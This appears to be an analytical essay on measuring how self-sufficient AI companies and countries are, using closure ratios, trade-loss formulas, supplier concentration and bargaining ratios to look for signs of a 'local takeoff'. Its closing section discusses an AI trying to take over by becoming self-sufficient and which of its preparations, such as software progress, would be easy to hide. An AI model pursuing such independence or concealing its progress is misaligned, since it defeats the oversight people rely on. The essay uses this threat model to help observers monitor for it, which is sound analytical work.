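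An industry can also look self-sufficient because it does very little. Of the 17 American manufacturing industries that Baldwin and colleagues studied, electronics spent the smallest share of its costs on suppliers, about a quarter. But electronics makers worldwide depend heavily on suppliers. American ones look less dependent because they make only a narrow range of goods. In the same way, an AI company that closed its data centres and only designed chips might pay less to outsiders but would be no better able to do without them.

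### Factories that build themselves

Engineers designing machines that copy themselves faced the same problem. In the summer of 1980, a NASA team worked on a design for an automated factory that would land on the Moon, mine the soil, and use it to expand itself. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, describe a 100-ton "seed" for such a factory and discuss "closure", meaning whether a system can supply all the materials, parts and assembly techniques it needs.

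The closure ratio, *c*, is the share of its inputs that a production system makes itself. The system imports the remaining 1 − *c*, so each dollar of imports supports 1/(1 − *c*) dollars of output. The table starts with Yudkowsky's example of a machine that makes a quarter of itself.

| Closure ratio | Output per dollar of imports |
|---|---|
| 25% | $1.33 |
| 90% | $10 |
| 96% | $25 |
| 99% | $100 |
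| 99.9% | $1,000 |

Freitas and Zachary (1981) report that studies of other kinds of space manufacturing had concluded that 90–96% self-sufficiency was achievable. Engineers call the parts that must still come from outside "vitamin parts", after the nutrients a body needs but can't make. These were mostly light and hard to make, such as ball bearings and precision instruments. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, quote an engineer who said microchips were at the top of everyone's list of such parts, because making a few ounces of chips takes many tons of equipment.

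The last few per cent of self-sufficiency are usually the hardest to reach. The NASA team calculated that a factory would have to process between 2 and 14 kilograms of lunar soil for each kilogram of machinery it built to get more than 90% of the materials it needed. To get all of them, it would have to process 45 kilograms if the machinery used only 18 chemical elements, and almost 3,000 kilograms if it used the 84 elements found in American industry. An AI project might likewise find it easier to simplify what it needs, perhaps by using an older kind of chip, than to make everything it now buys.

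A system with a high closure ratio can grow for a long time on few imports, but its imports have to grow as fast as it does. If the lunar factory doubled every year and made 96% of itself, it would need 4 tons of vitamin parts in its first year of growth and about 1,000 tons in its ninth. A project on Earth would eventually need the whole world's supply of whatever it still imported. If its share of that supply doubled every year, a closure ratio of 96% would postpone this by only 4.6 years compared with importing everything, and a ratio of 99% would postpone it by 6.6 years.

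One missing part can still stop a project's growth. Growth equals imports divided by 1 − *c*, so if imports fall to zero, growth does too, whether closure (*c*) is 25% or 99.9%. A data centre that lacks only its chips, for example, can't run any AI. But high closure makes it cheaper to prepare for a break in supply. To add $100 billion of capacity without deliveries, a project with 90% closure would have to store $10 billion of imported parts, and one with 99% closure only $1 billion. Stockpiling works best for parts that don't go out of date, which excludes AI chips.

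To calculate *c*, a project needs a complete list of the parts in its equipment and of the machines that make them, back to raw materials. Freitas and Zachary add three tests: whether the system can make every part, whether it can make enough of each, and whether it can make them fast enough. A single percentage can hide a failure on any of these. A workshop that produces one perfect chip a month passes the first test but makes far too few for an AI company.

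They also ask separately about matter, energy and information. An AI company whose models could direct all of its work would have complete information closure, but it could still buy all its machines and electricity. Information closure might be hard to recognise. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which AIs and robots do most of the work and nobody is sure how replaceable the few remaining people are.

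The choice of units can greatly change the result. Space engineers measured closure, or self-sufficiency, by weight because they were worried about freight costs. A data centre's weight is mostly concrete and metal, so a company that made those and imported every chip might score above 99%. It would score much lower by cost, because chips are the most expensive item in an AI data centre, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026).

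It also matters what the system is supposed to make. Freitas and Merkle write that Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit achieved nearly 100% closure in making cars about a century ago. The complex turned iron ore, coal and timber from Ford's own mines and forests into steel, engines and finished cars. The claim overstates Ford's independence, because the company's rubber plantations in Brazil never produced much and it gave them up in 1945. More importantly, a factory that makes every part of a car cannot necessarily make another car factory, which needs furnaces, presses and machine tools. An AI company could likewise do all the work on its models itself and still be unable to make the machines they run on.

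### The loss from ending trade

Economists have a formula for how much income a country would lose if it stopped trading:

loss = 1 − *x*^(1/*e*).

Here *x* is the share of its spending that goes on its own output, and *e* is the trade elasticity, which measures how readily buyers switch to domestic goods when foreign goods get more expensive. If *e* is 5, a 1% rise in the cost of foreign goods makes people buy about 5% less of them relative to domestic goods. *New Trade Models, Same Old Gains?* (Arkolakis, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare, 2012) showed that many models of trade lead to this formula.

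Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare compare the calculation to working out what a new breakfast cereal is worth to its buyers. Buyers would lose little without the cereal if they spend little on it or if another is almost as good. In 2000 the United States spent 93% of its money on its own output. With *e* at 5, it would lose 1.4% of its income if trade ended. A country that spent only 20% on its own output would lose 28%. The next table shows how much these results depend on *e*.

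| Share spent on own output | *e* = 10 | *e* = 5 | *e* = 1 | *e* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% | 10% |
| 93% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 7% | 52% |
| 20% | 15% | 28% | 80% | Almost 100% |

As *e* approaches zero, the loss approaches 100%, even for a buyer that gets just 1% of its goods from outside. The formula doesn't work for inputs that are useless without each other, such as a processor and its memory. If a project can't replace such an input, the project loses everything that depends on that input.

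The formula fails badly for Anthropic. If its staff's work counts as its own output, *x* is about 26%. With *e* at 5, the formula implies that the company would lose only 24% of its real income if every supplier cut it off, when in fact it would have no computers. The usual value of *e* comes from goods like clothes and cars, which buyers can replace with something similar made at home, but Anthropic has nothing of its own to replace a rented data centre.

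Estimates vary a lot even for countries. Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare put the American loss from ending trade at about 2% in the simplest model and about 8% in one that treats industries separately and lets them buy parts from each other. They add that losses could be much larger for a country without essential resources such as oil, and larger at first everywhere, because workers and machines take time to move to new jobs. There is little direct evidence to check these estimates against, since countries hardly ever stop trading. The best American example is Thomas Jefferson's embargo in the early nineteenth century.

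The formula also concerns the size of an economy, whereas Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about growth. A country could lose 2% of its income once and then grow as fast as before. But a project that lost its chip supply might lose little income in the first month and almost all of its growth.

Nobody seems to have estimated *e* for an AI company. An economist could measure how much less computing power companies rented when prices rose in early 2026, but this would mostly show how easily they could switch suppliers. Self-sufficiency depends on how easily they could switch to producing their own computing power. Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare make the same complaint about trade research, where most estimates come from buyers switching between foreign countries.

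### Alternatives at the narrowest step

The formulas for spending and closure leave out how hard each input is to replace. A rough way to include this is to count the suppliers at each step of the chain and take the smallest number:

independent routes = min(*n*₁, *n*₂, *n*₃, …).

Anthropic can run its models on four families of chips, but the most advanced chips all depend on ASML's EUV machines. So Anthropic has only one fully independent supply route, however many chip designers it uses. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) makes the same point about countries. Adding a second chip designer does little to reduce dependence if both designers need the same foundry, packaging line or memory supplier.

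In June 2026, the US government restricted Anthropic's newest models, and businesses that used them through different cloud platforms all lost access at the same time. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) explains that this happened because the duty to comply fell on Anthropic rather than on the platforms. A customer with accounts at three cloud companies still had only one supplier of Claude.

A count of suppliers gives a company with 90% of a market the same weight as one with 5%. Economists correct for this with a concentration index, which adds up the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares. The index is 10,000 when one company has the whole market and 5,000 when two have half each. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the equivalent number of equal-sized suppliers. The indices below come from *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the AI supply chain.

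| Input | Concentration index | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-design software | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Leading AI models, by company | About 500 | About 20 |
| Leading AI models, by country | Over 5,000 | Fewer than 2 |

American competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800. The market for AI models is far below this when each company is counted separately, and far above it when companies are grouped by country. There are therefore plenty of alternatives for a business worried only about one developer going bankrupt, but almost none for a government worried about losing access to both American and Chinese models.

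Market shares are fairly easy to find, but they don't show whether a supplier could take on a new customer. If all three memory makers have sold all their output, a project that loses one of them can't simply switch to the others. Suppliers can also fail together. Baldwin and colleagues argue that many recent supply shocks hit whole systems at once rather than single companies, so two foundries on the same fault line give a project less protection than two that would fail independently.

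The other half of this measure is the time a project would need to replace the input that is hardest to replace. If it can work on several replacements at once, the total is the time the longest one takes. If one has to wait for another, their times add up. Suppose it would take eight years to develop a substitute for an EUV machine, three to build a chip plant, and two more to tune the plant. The project could build the plant while it developed the machine, but it would need both before it could start tuning, so the total would be ten years.

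Estimates of how long it would take to replace a supplier are engineers' guesses. The best evidence comes from attempts to do it, such as the Chinese EUV programme and Elon Musk's Terafab. A guess can be much too long if someone finds a way to do without the input, since a project needs computing power rather than any particular machine. Better AI might also speed up the engineering. A guess can be too short if it assumes that suppliers will sell their tools and know-how to a company that wants to replace them.

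### Who would lose more from a break

A project that depends on a supplier is safer if the supplier also depends on the project. One way to compare the two is

bargaining ratio = project's loss / supplier's loss,

with each loss measured as a percentage of that company's own yearly output. The higher the ratio, the more the project needs the deal compared with its supplier. The supplier's loss is the share of its sales that go to the project, multiplied by the fraction of those goods it couldn't sell to anyone else.

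Suppose a project would lose 80% of its output in the first year after a break with a supplier, and the project accounts for 10% of that supplier's sales. During a shortage, the supplier could resell nine tenths of the goods the project would have bought and lose only 1% of its sales, so the ratio of the project's loss to the supplier's would be 80. In a glut, the supplier might resell none of them and lose 10%, which would lower the ratio to 8. If the project grew to 60% of the supplier's sales and nobody else wanted the goods, the ratio would be about 1.3.

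The project in this example depends equally on the supplier in all three cases, but its bargaining position changes with other customers' demand and the size of its own orders. In AI, both can change within a year, as they did when the chip shortage of early 2026 gave way to a surplus. A project that grows much faster than the other customers will also become more important to its suppliers unless it spreads its orders among more of them.

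Calculating the ratio requires the project's contracts and a good estimate of what the supplier could get for the same goods elsewhere. Even then, equal percentages don't mean equal harm. A large, profitable supplier could survive losing 20% of its sales for a year, while a project with huge debts might not. The ratio also leaves out motives other than this year's sales. A supplier that thinks its customer is about to take over the market might accept a large loss to prevent that.

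Governments also complicate the comparison, because they can block sales that both the buyer and the seller want. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) points out that no one in the supply chain is fully self-sufficient. The United States depends on ASML, for example, but ASML gets its EUV light sources from San Diego. If the two cut ties completely, both might have to stop building new capacity.

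### A profile of three projects

No single number covers every part of a project's self-sufficiency, so it is better to report several. Spending and immediate losses mainly help show whether the project could keep running, while closure and replacement times help show whether it could grow. A useful first measure of whether it could improve is how much progress comes from better software rather than more hardware.

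The table compares a company that rents its computing (Anthropic), one that owns much of it (Google), and a country. Entries marked "documented" come from published figures, and those marked "guess" are rough judgements that could be very wrong.

| | Anthropic | Google's AI work | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running: spending that goes to outsiders | 74% of staff and computing costs (documented) | 60–80% (guess) | 8% directly, 11.4% along the full chain, for the whole economy in 2014 (documented) |
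| Running: AI output lost in the first year if all outside supplies stopped | Nearly all (guess) | Most (guess) | 10–30% (guess) |
| Growing: closure ratio for new AI hardware, by cost | Near 0% (documented) | 10–30% (guess) | 50–70% (guess) |
| Growing: suppliers of the hardest input, EUV machines | 1 (documented) | 1 (documented) | 1 (documented) |
| Growing: years to replace that supplier | Over 10 (guess) | Over 10 (guess) | 5–10 (guess) |
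| Improving: progress from software | 75–83% (documented estimate) | Similar (guess) | Similar (guess) |
| Who would lose more from a break with the main supplier | Anthropic (guess) | Google (guess) | Unclear |

Google and Anthropic probably pay similar shares of their AI costs to outsiders, because Google had to buy most of the hardware it owns. But owning the hardware means Google can't lose access to it because a provider stops renting to it. Google would still lose most of its AI output if all outside supplies stopped, since it gets most of its electricity from others. If only chip deliveries stopped, Google could keep running for years, while Anthropic could do so only if its providers kept renting hardware to it.

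Google's closure ratio for hardware is higher because it does much of the design work on its own AI chips. A better estimate would need a breakdown of what Google pays others for design, manufacturing, memory and packaging, which it doesn't publish.

The United States is by far the most self-sufficient country at running AI. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that it and China together control about 90% of the computing power for advanced AI, and most American data centres use American electricity. The 10–30% guess allows for chips that fail, shortages of spare parts and some disruption to the rest of the economy.

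The American figure for growth makes the country look more self-sufficient than it is. Nvidia keeps more than half the price of its chips after direct production costs, and this money counts as American output when closure is measured by cost. If TSMC's plants in Taiwan stopped, Nvidia couldn't use that money to make the missing chips. If closure were measured by the chips the country could produce without any foreign machines, parts or materials, the ratio would be close to zero for the most advanced chips. The United States might replace ASML sooner than a company could, because it already makes the light sources for EUV machines and has engineers who use the machines, but it would have to learn to make the mirrors.

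The figures for improvement are the least reliable. The estimate for Anthropic assumes that its researchers keep getting more chips for experiments. Much of the software progress also depends on people who could leave and on ideas that others publish, and nobody has measured how much of this progress Anthropic could achieve alone.

### Changes that would point to a local takeoff

A project's numbers have to be compared with its rivals'. If AI helps every company make its software more efficient and build its own power plants, they all become more self-sufficient and none pulls ahead. This would be a sign of a global takeoff. A local takeoff becomes more likely if one project's numbers improve while its rivals' stay about the same.

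The clearest sign of self-sufficiency would be a project that kept widening its lead for a year while its stock of chips grew more slowly than its rivals'. That would indicate that its suppliers had little power to hold it back. So far, the leading companies have all been adding chips too quickly to provide such a test.

A sharp fall in the time needed to replace suppliers would matter almost as much. A project can safely break with a supplier only if it can replace that supplier before its lead runs out. In the earlier example, even a project with five times as many chips as its rival kept its lead for only about two years without deliveries. That project would have to cut the time needed to replace its hardest-to-replace input from more than ten years to less than two. If a project's own plant produced working test chips without ASML's machines, that would be strong evidence that replacement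 times were falling sharply.

A rising closure ratio is a weaker sign because a project can raise it by making the easy parts. If Anthropic built its own data centres, power plants and servers, its ratio might rise from near 0% to 40% by cost while it remained unable to add a single chip by itself. A rise at the narrowest step is more informative than a much larger rise in the average. A change in the outside share is a weaker sign still, because that share falls whenever suppliers cut their prices.

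A project could also move towards a local takeoff while remaining completely dependent on outside suppliers. If it signed an exclusive contract for most of TSMC's advanced chips, its own number of suppliers wouldn't change, but its rivals would struggle to buy comparable chips elsewhere. So an observer should track how many suppliers the rivals have left and what share of each supplier's sales goes to the project. If that share rose above half, the supplier would have trouble dropping the project as a customer.

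The project might stop publishing figures as it pulled ahead, or might never have published any. Cotra suggests that an AI trying to take over would also try to become more self-sufficient, and that people could watch for signs of this. Software progress is easy to hide, but chip plants are harder to hide because they take years to build, use a lot of power and need machines from suppliers. A project trying to replace its suppliers would probably have to place very large orders with them first.
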